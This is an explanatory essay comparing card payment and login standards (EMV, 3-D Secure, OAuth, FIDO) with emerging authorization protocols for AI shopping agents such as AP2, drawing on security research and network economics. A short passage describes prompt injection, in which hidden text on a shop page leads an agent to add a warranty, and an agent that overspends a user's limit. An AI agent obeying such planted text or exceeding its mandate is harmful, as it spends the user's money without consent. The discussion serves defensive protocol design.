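# What payment and identity standards predict about authorization protocols for AI agents

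## How a payment, a login or an agent's action is authorized

An authorization protocol is an agreed set of messages by which one party proves that it may act on another's account or money. Card payments use one, and so does the "Sign in with Google" button on another company's website. Industry groups wrote most of these protocols. EMV governs chip cards, 3-D Secure adds a check to online card payments, OAuth lets an app act on a user's account without the user's password, and FIDO replaces passwords with cryptographic keys. In each case, firms with different interests bargained over the design for years, and some protections became optional or disappeared as the standard spread.

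Since 2025, companies have been writing similar protocols for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions for a user, such as placing an order. Some of the same organisations are involved. For example, Google announced that an agent standard it had developed with Mastercard would go to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the FIDO login standards. The older standards are therefore the closest evidence of how the new ones may turn out, though agents raise a problem that cards and logins mostly did not.

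### One card payment

Suppose Maria buys a $110 pair of shoes in a shop. The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* describes the steps. The terminal shows the total and Maria presents her card. The shop's system sends the amount and the card details to the acquirer, the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. The acquirer passes them through the card network, a company such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave Maria the card. The issuer checks that she has enough money or credit and sends its approval or refusal back through the network. The money moves later, when the terminal sends the day's payments to the acquirer in a batch and the acquirer collects the funds from the issuers.

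So the issuer decides without seeing either Maria or the shoes. It relies on the data the terminal sends and on the contracts that govern the payment. Card networks sign those contracts with issuers and acquirers, and usually have none with shoppers or shops, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025), a British study. To take part, an issuer or acquirer must accept the network's rules, including those on who covers the loss when a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

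### One delegated login

Suppose Maria wants a budgeting app to read the receipts in her email. She could give the app her email password, but then it could do everything she can do, including lock her out. Delegated login, which usually uses the OAuth standard, avoids this. The app sends her browser to the identity provider, the company that holds her account and checks who she is. She signs in there, so the app never learns her password. She then sees a page that names the app and the access it wants, and agrees. The identity provider gives the app a token, a digital credential that the app attaches to every request it makes to the mail server.

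On the provider's page, Maria proves who she is, which is authentication, and decides what the app may do, which is authorization. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, makes the same distinction. A card issuer approves a payment once, for one amount, but a token typically works for many requests until it expires. A bearer token works for whoever holds it.

### An agent that buys shoes

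Maria tells an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes once they cost less than $120. Two nights later a shop cuts the price, and the agent fills a basket and pays while she is asleep. Every check described so far can succeed, because the card is real, the token is valid, and the agent is the program she chose. But these checks don't establish that Maria authorized this purchase. Card payments and logins rely on her presence as evidence of what she wants, because she holds the card or presses the button herself, and she wasn't present when the agent paid.

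Google released AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in 2025. Its first version lists the questions that existing payment systems handle badly: what proves that the user authorized a particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, what happens when the agent misreads an instruction or invents a product detail, and who is accountable afterwards.

Most card fraud involves a thief, but an agent can go wrong without one. It might read "under $120" as the price before shipping and pay $131, or follow hidden text on a shop's page that tells agents to add a warranty. Such planted instructions are called prompt injection. In its February 2026 consultation on agent identity, NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, asked for comments on controls against prompt injection. Identity checks catch impostors, but a misled agent passes them because its identity is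 genuine. For that reason, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the later version, treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

Asking Maria again would close most of the gap. *AI Identity* describes an existing method in which the agent contacts the identity provider directly, the provider sends a prompt to the user's registered device, and the agent gets its token only after the user approves. But a prompt in the middle of the night defeats the purpose of sending an agent. The alternative is to write down Maria's wishes in advance, in a form that the shop and the bank can check. This is the idea behind a mandate, a signed statement of what a user allows an agent to buy.

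### Seven security properties

Seven properties are enough to compare card payments, logins and agent purchases. The right-hand column lists the failure that each property prevents in Maria's case.

| Property | Meaning | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder binding | A credential works only for the person, device or agent that received it | A thief copies the agent's credential and shops with it |
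| Transaction binding | An approval is valid for one specific action, amount and recipient | An approval for $110 shoes also pays for a $400 coat |
| User verification | A check, such as a PIN or fingerprint, shows that the rightful person is present | Someone who picks up Maria's unlocked phone instructs the agent |
| Informed consent | The person sees accurately what she is approving before she approves it | The screen shows shoes, and the order includes a subscription |
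| Limited authority | A delegated permission carries limits that the receiving side enforces | The $120 ceiling exists only in the agent's instructions |
| Revocation | The user or provider can cancel a credential or permission before it expires | Maria changes her mind and the agent buys anyway |
| Evidence | Records let an outsider establish later who approved what | Maria, the shop and the agent's developer give the bank three accounts |

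A protocol can have some of these properties and lack others. A PIN can verify the user while a rigged terminal displays one amount and charges another. A token may carry strict limits and still work for anyone who steals it. A signature can fully bind a transaction even if the signer never saw its contents.

A limit on an agent's authority depends on the receiving side to enforce it. An agent told not to spend more than $120 may ignore that instruction if it is misled. If the shop or the bank refuses anything above $120, the limit holds even when the agent is misled. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on what users may delegate to agents, calls for permission that is "explicit, granular, task-specific, revocable", so that permission to do one job does not become general permission to act inside the account.

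*Delegation Rights* proposes that a user should be able to revoke an agent's authority without closing the account. A shopper who can stop an unwanted merchant only by cancelling her card has a crude form of revocation, because cancelling also stops every other payment on that card. Revocation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. If several people or agents have granted access to a shared agent, cancelling one grant should not cut off the others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a research system, VERA, that keeps access open while at least one independent line of authorization remains valid. Passing work between agents also makes it harder to prove who authorized an action. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of three agents trace the authority back to the person who began it.

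A dropped property is one that a standard omits, makes optional or leaves unenforced in ordinary use. Specifications use "MUST" for a requirement, "RECOMMENDED" for advice and "MAY" for a free choice. AP2's later version, for example, recommends but does not require the shortest workable expiry time for a purchase the user will not be present to approve. Unenforced properties are harder to spot, because the specification looks complete and only a study of real deployments can show that few firms run the check. A property is not dropped just because one shop fails to enforce it. Dropping a property is not always a mistake. An issuer that watches for unusual spending may stop more fraud per dollar than a PIN would, and a protocol has to be adopted to protect anyone.

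### Why a common standard, and why the best design may lose

If each shop dealt directly with each bank, a thousand shops and a hundred banks would need 100,000 agreements. With one shared set of messages and rules, each shop and bank needs only one connection. AP2's first version makes the same argument for agents. It warns that without a common protocol, a user's agent would work only at some shops, and small merchants would struggle to pay for several integrations. The arithmetic is sound, even though AP2's sponsors would gain if it became the common protocol.

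*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways firms can reach compatibility: uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. These routes differ in how long they take, how likely they are to succeed and how much competition survives. With any of them, the winning design may not be the best one, for reasons economists worked out in the 1980s.

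A network effect exists when a product is worth more to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built the standard model. Each buyer takes at most one unit and values it at r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer alone and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y users. Buyers form their expectations, then firms choose how much to sell, and Katz and Shapiro count an outcome as an equilibrium only if the expectations come true. If A is the highest r among buyers and z is total sales, firm i can charge

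p = A + v(yᵢ) − z.

The firms' products are identical and cost nothing to make, so the price depends on how large a network people expect.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two firms compete and can make their products compatible for free. A is 10, and v is 0 for an empty network, 8 for 6 users, 14 for 12 users and 17 for 18 users.

| What buyers expect | Units sold | Price | Profit |
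|---|---|---|---|
| Two incompatible networks, equally large | 6 and 6 | 6 | 36 and 36 |
| Two incompatible networks, everyone on the first | 12 and 0 | 12 | 144 and 0 |
| Two compatible networks | 9 and 9 | 9 | 81 and 81 |

The first two rows have the same products and buyers but different beliefs. In the second row, the shunned firm could charge at most 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, so it sells nothing. If its product were worth 1 more to every buyer, it could charge at most −1 and would still sell nothing.

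The last row shows why a dominant firm resists opening its network. Compatibility would cut its profit from 144 to 81, even though buyers and firms together would gain. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes when it costs more than it is worth.

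A new standard is also at a disadvantage when users cannot all switch to it at once. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that the first to switch bear more than their share of the burden, because they have few others to connect with until more users follow. The first shop with a chip terminal sees few chip cards, and the first bank to issue chip cards finds few terminals that accept them. Farrell and Saloner call the resulting delay "excess inertia". They also identified the opposite failure, in which a new standard is adopted too easily because those who adopt it ignore the users they strand on the old one.

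Lock-in occurs when leaving a standard or provider costs more than staying, even if a better one exists. Switching costs lock people in even without network effects. A shop that changes its payment provider must replace equipment and retrain staff, and a user who changes identity provider must repair every login that used the old one. The rule of thumb from economics textbooks, which Ross Anderson gives in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), is that a firm's customer base is worth about as much as it would cost all those customers to leave. If each of a million customers would spend $50 of money and effort to leave, the customer base is worth about $50 million. Anderson refers readers to Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's *Information Rules* (1998) for the fuller theory.

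Visa and Mastercard carried over 95% of British card payments by value in 2021, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Shops accept both, while a shopper usually prefers one way to pay for a given type of purchase, so a shop that refuses either network risks losing the sale. Mastercard told the regulator that the danger of a sudden shift to a rival makes large networks compete. The regulator replied that the features that make such a shift possible can also protect the dominant networks, and it saw no evidence that competition for cardholders held down the fees on the merchants' side.

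Some economists do not accept that network effects are a special problem. Stephen Margolis has argued that economists, dazzled by new technology, treat it as different in kind from the ordinary goods that markets handle well. An entrenched standard does not prove that the market failed, because the alternatives may have been worse or more expensive. Anyone who claims that a better design lost has to name the design and say what it would have cost.

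### Who pays for security and who benefits

Security does badly in this kind of race because a new platform needs to attract developers. Anderson observed that compulsory security makes their work harder and the platform less attractive to them. The rational course is therefore to ship early, win the market and repair the defects later, but by then the installed base makes repairs difficult.

The other difficulty is that the party able to prevent a loss is often not the one that suffers it. Anderson's best-known example is disputed cash machine withdrawals. In America, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money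 more effectively.

A liability shift uses this mechanism on purpose. It is a rule that moves the cost of fraud to the party that did not use the new security method. Take a merchant with invented figures. New terminals would cost $2,000 a year, and counterfeit cards cause $5,000 a year of losses at its tills, all of which the issuers absorb. The merchant upgrades only if

cost of upgrade < fraud loss it bears without the upgrade − fraud loss it bears with it.

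Under the old rule the right-hand side is 0 − 0, so the merchant keeps its old terminals, although upgrading would save $3,000 a year overall if it stopped the fraud. If the card network then makes merchants without the new terminals pay for counterfeit fraud, the right-hand side becomes $5,000 − 0 and the merchant upgrades, even though the terminals and their price haven't changed. A smaller shop with $800 a year of such fraud still doesn't upgrade, so criminals can still use counterfeit cards there.

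In the same example, suppose that the new terminals stop only $500 of the $5,000 in fraud. The merchant still upgrades, because liability for the other $4,500 returns to the issuers once it has complied. Together, the parties spend $2,000 to prevent $500 of fraud. A liability shift therefore rewards a merchant for adopting the method whether or not it works, so high adoption after a shift is weak evidence of better security.

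Liability can also move to someone who cannot prevent the loss. Anderson noted that digital signature laws shifted the risk of a forged signature from the bank that built and relied on the system to the person alleged to have signed. A signed instruction to a shopping agent could have the same effect. Depending on the rules for signatures, Maria's may show that the agent exceeded her limit, or it may leave her paying for a purchase she never understood.

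## EMV chip cards in Europe, 1994 to 2010

A magnetic stripe gives a terminal the same data at every payment, so anyone who reads Maria's stripe once can write a copy that works as well as her card. The issuer receives correct data and approves the payment. *Chip and Spin*, a 2005 critique by the Cambridge researchers Anderson, Bond and Murdoch, describes this copying as the largest single problem with stripe cards.

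Europay, Mastercard and Visa, whose initials give EMV its name, developed the standard in the mid-1990s. EMVCo, a consortium of card networks, maintains it. An EMV card has a chip that can hold a secret key and use it without revealing it, whereas a magnetic stripe only stores data for a terminal to read. British banks marketed the system as "Chip and PIN" and promised that the chip would stop counterfeiting and that a PIN typed at the till would stop thieves from using stolen cards.

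EMV is a toolkit for building payment protocols. Each issuer chooses its signature methods and codes and sets hundreds of options, within the card networks' rules. The description below follows the version British banks chose.

### One chip payment in three phases

Maria buys the $110 shoes again, this time with a chip card.

The first phase is card authentication. The card sends the terminal its records, such as the card number and expiry date. The issuer signed some of these records before it sent Maria the card. The card also supplies certificates that link the issuer's signing key to a root key of the card network. Every terminal stores that root key, so it can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

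The next step is cardholder verification. The card holds a list of the methods its issuer accepts, in order of preference. In *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues reported that the British cards they examined listed a PIN first, then a signature, then no check at all. The terminal may skip a method it cannot perform. A vending machine, for example, may have no keypad and cannot compare signatures. In Maria's case, the terminal passes her PIN to the card, which compares it with the PIN it stores and replies yes or no. No digital signature or authentication code protects that reply. Cash machines instead encrypt the PIN and send it to the issuer, which checks it.

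In the last phase, transaction authorization, the terminal sends the card a description of the payment. The card returns a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the right secret key can produce or check:

code = MACₖ(T, n, R)

T is the terminal's description of the payment, including the amount, the currency, the date, a random number and the terminal's record of the checks so far. n counts the card's payments, and R is the card's own record of the payment. Only the card and the issuer hold the key K, so the terminal cannot check the code and must forward it to the issuer. The issuer checks the code, Maria's funds and reports of stolen cards. Its answer includes another code, which the card checks. The card then produces a final code, and the terminal sends it to the issuer and keeps a copy in case of a dispute.

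The code gives the issuer holder binding, because only the genuine card has K, and transaction binding, because T contains the amount. User verification depends on the second phase. Informed consent is missing, because the card has no screen and Maria has to trust the terminal's display. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch described a diner who enters her PIN to pay for lunch while a rigged terminal relays her card's messages to a jeweller's shop, where an accomplice is buying a diamond, and every code in that payment is valid. The attack requires two criminals to act at the same time, which limits its scale.

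### Three kinds of card, and why banks chose the cheapest

EMV offers three methods of card authentication, each dearer than the one before.

| Method | What the terminal checks | Who signs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | A signature on fixed card data | The issuer, once, before it sends out the card | A copied card can present the same signature |
| Dynamic | A signature on a fresh random number from the terminal | The card, with its own private key | The terminal cannot tell whether the payment code is genuine |
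| Combined | A signature that also covers the payment details and the payment code | The card, with its own private key | The card's reply to the PIN check still has no protection |

Until 2009 every British bank issued static cards. A criminal could copy the records and the issuer's signature to a blank chip and program the chip to accept any PIN. The copy lacked K, so an issuer would reject its code. But an offline terminal sends its codes to the bank only after the customer has left with the goods. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch observed that a static chip card was less secure than a stripe at such a terminal, because the counterfeiter did not even need the PIN.

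*Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) estimates that the banks saved perhaps $1 a card over 70 million accounts. It was reasonable to bet that copied chips would not be a serious problem, because most British terminals had a permanent connection to the banks, and criminals used copied static cards only on a small scale, in France. Spanish banks had cut fraud by more than French banks without using chips, by making terminals request approval for every payment.

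The cheap static cards had a second defect that did more damage. They could not do the cryptography needed for the terminal to encrypt the PIN before sending it to the card. EMV made PIN encryption optional, and British banks did not use it.

### The British rollout, 2003 to 2006

Fraud on lost and stolen cards fell after the rollout. Counterfeit fraud, which the chip was meant to prevent, paused for about two years and then climbed to £169.8 million in 2008, 18% more than in 2007. Counterfeit fraud took five years to return to its earlier level, according to *EMV*, a later review of the European experience in Communications of the ACM. A broader British total, which includes cheque and online banking fraud, was £563.1 million in 2004, £491.2 million in 2006 and £704.3 million in 2008. *Payment Security* (Murdoch, 2014) puts that total at £410.6 million in 2011 and £518.9 million in 2013.

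Counterfeiting rose because old and new technology overlapped. Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work abroad and in machines without a chip reader. Most British chips also stored a full copy of the stripe data and sent it to the terminal unencrypted. Before the rollout, British customers signed in shops and used PINs only at cash machines, so a criminal who tampered with a shop terminal could not collect the PINs needed to withdraw cash. After the rollout, customers typed their PINs in shops, and a rigged terminal could record both the stripe data and the PIN. Criminals then made stripe cards and used them to withdraw money at cash machines, often in countries that had not adopted EMV.

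Fraud in France had fallen when banks introduced chips, then risen again as criminals took stolen French cards to Germany and Britain, where terminals still read the magnetic stripe. In 2005, Anderson, Bond and Murdoch predicted a similar surge in cross-border fraud for Britain.

In 2002 Visa recommended a cheap defence, which was to store a different check value on the chip so that data read from it could not be used to make a working stripe card. APACS, the British banks' trade association, stated that the new value was mandatory on cards issued from January 2008. Drimer and colleagues found that some banks were still issuing cards in 2008 with an exact copy of the stripe data on the chip.

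These figures don't show what would have happened without chips. Some people in the industry told Murdoch and colleagues, who had no estimate of their own, that the system had saved more than it cost, but offered no figures. Part of the later rise came from fraud moving online, where the chip gave no protection. The record does support the narrower conclusion that the PIN made a stolen card harder to use, while the decision to have customers enter it unencrypted in shops made a copied stripe more valuable.

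### Terminals that passed their tests

Security now depended on the terminal. Shops bought terminals from lists of bank-approved models, which had to resist tampering. Drimer and colleagues bought two of the most widely used models in Britain online, each for less than $20. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four criteria. One was that defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal. The researchers found that neither model met any of the four, and that they could extract customers' card details and PINs at trivial cost. Yet both models protected the banks' and merchants' secrets fairly well.

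One of the two, made by Ingenico, also carried the label "Common Criteria Evaluated". Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing product security, which GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, oversaw in Britain. GCHQ told Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson that it had no responsibility for the terminal because it had only been "evaluated", never "certified". They reported in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory that APACS would not name.

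Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their terminals, which gave the laboratories reason to be lenient. The bodies that licensed the laboratories could in principle have disciplined them, but appear never to have revoked a licence. Drimer and colleagues also conceded that the laboratories might have faced an impossible task, since perhaps nobody could build a cheap, compact terminal that met the requirements. They proposed that licensing bodies pay outsiders $10,000 or more for each flaw found in an approved product, so that careless testing would cost those bodies money.

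APACS kept the terminals in service. It replied that the attack was harder than the researchers described, that it made no economic sense for criminals, and that the few compromises in Britain had been detected quickly. Around the same time, a British court convicted a man of a £2 million fraud that used tampered terminals.

Certification and the EMV agreements kept new entrants out of the terminal market, even though criminals were compromising many certified terminals every year. In the United States, a young company called Square was giving small traders a card reader that plugged into a phone. According to Anderson, Bond and colleagues in *Might Financial Cryptography Kill Financial Innovation?*, a similar service in an EMV country would have to supply certified tamper-resistant hardware and sign the EMV agreements. With VeriFone about to buy its rival Hypercom, they expected the market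 to shrink to two large makers, VeriFone and Ingenico.

The same researchers acknowledged that the banks had a serious argument for the rule, since malicious software on an ordinary phone could harvest card details and PINs. Along with certification, the way merchants got their terminals contributed to concentration. All but the largest tended to get them from their bank, and many banks offered only one make. Market pressure had worked at least once before the consolidation. In 2006 Shell withdrew chip terminals from its British fuel stations after a tampering fraud, and the supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business and left the market.

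### How the losses moved to merchants and cardholders

Under British cheque law, a forged signature was void, so customers owed nothing for purchases that a thief had signed for with their stolen cards. In practice, the banks bore the loss. When they introduced chip cards, the banks changed their terms so that merchants paid for disputed payments made with a signature. If the records showed that a PIN had been used, the banks could try to hold the cardholder liable by arguing that she must have been careless or complicit, on the grounds that nobody else knew the number.

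For merchants, this was the usual liability shift, and it encouraged adoption. British shops rarely offered to accept a signature instead of a PIN, because they would then bear the fraud losses. Cardholders could not buy an upgrade, inspect a terminal or choose a safer card, although a few asked for signature-only cards, in some cases to avoid the liability that came with a PIN.

The PIN also changed what fraud victims had to prove. An expert can usually identify a forged signature, but a correct PIN looks the same whoever types it, so victims had to show that they had not let anyone learn theirs. The banks' voluntary code required "reasonable care" but set no standard of proof for refusing a refund. In 2008 the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British policy group, complained that the ombudsman who handled such disputes traditionally sided with the banks, and that legal costs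 kept customers of ordinary means out of court. A June 2009 survey found that one in five British fraud victims had lost money for good.

Much of the evidence about refused refunds comes from the Cambridge researchers, who advised customers in disputes. They saw only the cases that had gone badly, so these cases show how a bank's records could be wrong but not how often banks were wrong.

### A PIN check with two different records

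In a single chip payment, the terminal could record that the PIN was correct while the card recorded that it had received no request to check one. Murdoch and colleagues traced this mismatch to the design of EMV itself.

The terminal's record, part of T, mainly lists possible failures, such as a wrong PIN or a broken keypad. If nothing failed, the list is blank and does not show which method succeeded. The card's record, R, often shows whether the card checked a PIN, but each issuer chooses the format of R, and the terminal cannot read it. The issuer can read R but does not reliably know which method the terminal used. To the issuer, the payment looks like a plausible one from a shop whose terminal could not take a PIN.

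Because the card's reply to the PIN check is unprotected, a thief who can alter the messages between card and terminal can create this mismatch and pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN. Murdoch and colleagues demonstrated the flaw in live payments, using their own cards from every major British bank. Cards that used dynamic or combined authentication were also vulnerable, because those methods check that the card is genuine, and a stolen card passes that check.

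To confirm the flaw, the researchers had to piece together 14 facts from four EMV manuals and a separate Visa specification, and they could establish three of those facts only by experiment. The core manuals totaled 707 pages. The designers had worked without open outside review, and banks had already spent heavily on implementation by the time the documents became public. Two researchers noticed in 1999 that nothing authenticated the PIN check. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch suspected the weakness in 2005 but did not test it because they feared legal action. After the 2010 paper, some people in the industry claimed that the card networks had known about the flaw since 2002.

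### Poor evidence

The terminal could now print "Verified by PIN" on a receipt when the card had checked no PIN. R would have shown whether the card had checked one, because the code protects R. But when Murdoch and colleagues asked banks for it on behalf of customers, the banks almost always refused. Banks commonly kept transaction logs for only 120 days, and they either destroyed the disputed card or told the customer to do so. In Job v Halifax, the bank's logs were gone by the trial, although the customer had disputed the withdrawals.

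Merchants could also misreport how a payment was authorized. Communications of the ACM described a man whose card was stolen in Turkey. His bank refused a refund because the shop had reported that a PIN was used, but he obtained the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed.

Even an accurate and complete log could mislead. Bond, Choudary and colleagues found in *Chip and Skim* (2014) that some cash machines and terminals generated predictable numbers where EMV requires random ones. A criminal with brief access to a card could exploit this to make a later payment that was indistinguishable, in the bank's logs, from one made with a cloned card. Banks had been refusing refunds on the grounds that cloning was impossible.

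Murdoch and Anderson (2014), in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, argued that designers should plan for disputes as carefully as for payments. They asked for records that a bank can disclose in full without exposing other customers' cards, and for mechanisms that still leave a trace when an attacker has defeated the main checks. EMV's combined signature does not meet the second requirement, because the terminal checks it but sends the bank neither the signature nor the data needed to verify it.

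### The banks' replies and the repair

The industry's responses to the 2010 paper were not very consistent. Some respondents pointed to the fall in fraud on stolen cards. Others called the attack impractical because the equipment was bulky and a customer would soon cancel a stolen card. But criminals in France and Belgium are believed to have used the flaw to steal about €600,000 in 2010 and 2011, according to *The EMV Standard* (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, 2020). That sum is tiny compared with Britain's annual fraud losses, so the flaw probably mattered more for disputes than for the total amount of fraud.

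The banks' trade body, by then the UK Cards Association, said that no issuer would decide a suspected fraud based on a paper receipt. *Reliability of Chip & PIN evidence in banking disputes*, a post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, quoted a letter in which American Express relied on receipts in a dispute over £9,500. The company offered them as its only evidence that the thief had used the PIN, and declined to release the logs that would have settled the question. The ombudsman found against the customer.

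Some respondents blamed the issuers, since EMV does not prescribe what an issuer should check. The issuers referred the researchers back to the card networks and trade associations.

The practical fix was for the issuer to compare the terminal's record of the PIN check with the card's. Britain's standard for messages between terminals and acquirers already required both records, but the attack had still succeeded in live tests, so the issuers were not making the comparison. Murdoch and colleagues suggested that the data might be lost between acquirer and issuer, or that terminals might fill in their record so unreliably that the check would reject honest customers. About four years later, an article in Communications of the ACM identified only one British bank that was trying the comparison.

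Even so, the great advantage of a back-end check was that a single bank could introduce it alone. Fixing the protocol properly needed agreement among card networks, thousands of banks, terminal makers and merchants. The one quick innovation on top of EMV had the same advantage as the back-end check. When criminals began stealing online banking passwords, some banks gave customers small readers that used the chip card to generate login codes. Anderson and colleagues noted that only the issuing bank had to change its systems.

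### A formal analysis of the whole standard

Researchers had found EMV's flaws one at a time, but Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo tried to look for all the design flaws at once. They spent more than six months translating over 2,000 pages of specification into a model for Tamarin, a program that searches every possible run of a protocol for one that breaks a stated property. They assumed an attacker who can read, block and alter every message between card and terminal but cannot break the cryptography.

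They tested three main properties. The bank should never reject a payment that the terminal has accepted. The terminal should accept a payment only if the card, and the bank where it is involved, agree on the details, including how the cardholder proved her identity. The bank should accept a payment only if it and the card agree on those same details. Their 40 configurations combine card types, verification methods, and online and offline approval.

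| Type of payment | Configurations | Unable to occur | Secure on all three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inserted in the terminal | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Visa contactless | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mastercard contactless | 12 | 3 | 5 |

All three secure configurations for inserted cards use combined authentication, but only one, in which the issuer checks the PIN online, establishes electronically that the rightful person is present. For contactless cards, Mastercard's failures concern only low-value offline payments with the older card types. Visa's are more serious because, in its common configuration for larger payments, no signature or code protects the message that determines how the cardholder must prove her identity. In Mastercard's protocol, the payment code covers the equivalent data. Basin and colleagues confirmed the weakness with their own Visa cards in real shops, including a payment of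 about $190 without a PIN. As in the 2010 attack, a party relies on an unauthenticated statement about verification.

A secure result from this method applies only to the design. The model assumes that random numbers are unpredictable, so it could not have revealed the flaw that Bond and colleagues reported, and it does not cover rigged terminals.

Visa's specification already contained the secure configuration, as an option for special-purpose readers, but none of the more than ten live terminals that the researchers tried used it. They proposed that terminals send every payment online and always request and check the card's dynamic signature. Both changes need only new terminal software, with no change to the standard or to cards in circulation, and the researchers used Tamarin to verify that the repaired protocol has all three properties. Terminals that must work offline, such as some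 in transit systems and parking meters, would need a change to what the card signs, and so to the standard. Basin and colleagues argued that until the flaw is fixed, banks, EMVCo or Visa should pay for such fraud, because neither the cardholder nor the merchant can prevent it.

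## The US chip card without the PIN, 2011 to 2025

British banks introduced the chip and the PIN together. Most American issuers adopted the chip about ten years later and let customers keep signing. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) described the United States as the last major country to adopt the standard. Since 2003, the country had accounted for about half of the world's card fraud losses and about a quarter of its card payments. Governments had often pushed for the change in other countries, but American card networks brought it about through their own rules.

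### One date and one case that changed

Visa announced on August 9, 2011 that it would shift liability in October 2015, according to *Lee v. Visa USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2022). Mastercard followed in January 2012, and American Express and Discover also chose October 2015. The date for shops was October 1, but the networks twice postponed the date for fuel pumps, from October 2017 to October 2020 and then to April 2021.

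The rule changed who paid for fraud in only one of the four possible cases, because issuers already paid for most fraud in shops. The common summary, that it made whichever side had not upgraded pay, overstates the change.

| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who bears counterfeit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer, as before |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer, as before |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer, as before |
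| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant |

Doing nothing left issuers with their old losses but gave merchants new ones. Issuers collect from merchants through chargebacks. When a cardholder reports a payment she did not make and the issuer decides that the merchant is liable under the network's rules, the merchant's processor takes the money from the merchant's account. The merchant can dispute the chargeback and sometimes recovers the money.

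*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the networks had different rules for fraud on lost or stolen cards. Mastercard, American Express and Discover ranked a chip with a PIN above a chip without one, and moved the cost of this fraud to the side with the weaker method. Visa and the domestic PIN debit networks left the cost with the issuer.

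### Merchants who upgraded and still paid

The Congressional Research Service reported estimates of $6 billion to $8 billion for the whole transition, with merchants paying about three-quarters. A new terminal cost roughly $100 to $600. A chip card cost $1 to $4 to make, compared with 25 to 50 cents for a magnetic-stripe card.

Merchants who bought chip terminals remained liable for fraud until the terminals were certified to process chip payments. One New York supermarket chain spent about $700,000 to meet the deadline, but in March 2016 it was still waiting for certification and already paying for fraud. Banks said retailers had waited until the last minute. Retailers replied that the banks had financial ties to the companies that did the certifying and so had no reason to hurry. Hayashi and colleagues noted that the delays mainly hit small and mid-sized merchants, and that processors may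 have put large ones first.

Visa gave merchants some relief in 2016. From July, issuers could not charge back counterfeit fraud of less than $25, and from October they had to absorb any counterfeit payments beyond the tenth on one account. Both limits ran until April 2018.

Hayashi and colleagues measured the early effect by comparing merchant processors' data for the year to September 2014 and the year to September 2016. Merchants' fraud losses on signature-based card payments in shops rose sixfold as a share of sales. Merchants lost more than 9 basis points (9 cents per $100 of sales) on stripe payments, but only about 0.02 basis points when a chip card was used at a chip terminal. Total fraud on stripe payments had not risen, so most of the increase was a transfer of existing losses from issuers to merchants. Fraud may have grown in some places, since chargebacks also rose at fuel stations,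 where the liability shift had not yet happened. This suggests that criminals were using the stripe while they could.

Issuers generally bear the losses from fraud on chip payments, so a merchant's losses would be tiny however much fraud there was. The 0.02 figure therefore doesn't prove that chips stop fraud.

### Why most issuers kept the signature

The evidence before the change favoured the PIN. From 2004 to 2010, payments verified by signature accounted for 91% of fraud on American debit cards, and those verified by PIN for 9%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had studied five countries that adopted chips, and all five had used PINs. Nobody had data on how chips performed with signatures. Retailers argued for the PIN, and Jerome Powell, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, supported it in a June 2015 speech. That November, nine state attorneys general asked the networks and large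 banks to adopt it. Most issuers still used signatures on credit cards.

The issuers' finances help explain the choice. Issuers earn an interchange fee on each card payment, which the acquirer pays and passes on to the merchant. These fees came to $25.6 billion for Visa and Mastercard in the United States in 2009, according to Retail Systems' *Visa and Mastercard's $38bn US swipe‑fee settlement wins preliminary court approval*. Credit card fraud cost $5.33 billion in 2012, and issuers historically bore about 60% of such losses, or some $3.2 billion. On these figures, fee income was roughly eight times issuers' fraud losses, though the comparison is loose because the years differ.

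A PIN also adds little to a chip card except protection against loss and theft. On the debit networks that relied on signatures, fraud on lost or stolen cards was 1.6 basis points in 2015, compared with 9.0 for counterfeits. Suppose, with invented figures, that an issuer earns 150 basis points on each payment and a PIN would save it 2 by stopping all lost-or-stolen fraud. The PIN would still lose the issuer money if forgotten numbers and slower checkouts pushed more than 1.3% of its customers' spending onto other cards. An issuer that expected a PIN to annoy customers even mildly had reason to keep the signature, though this arithmetic doesn't establish that issuers reasoned this way.

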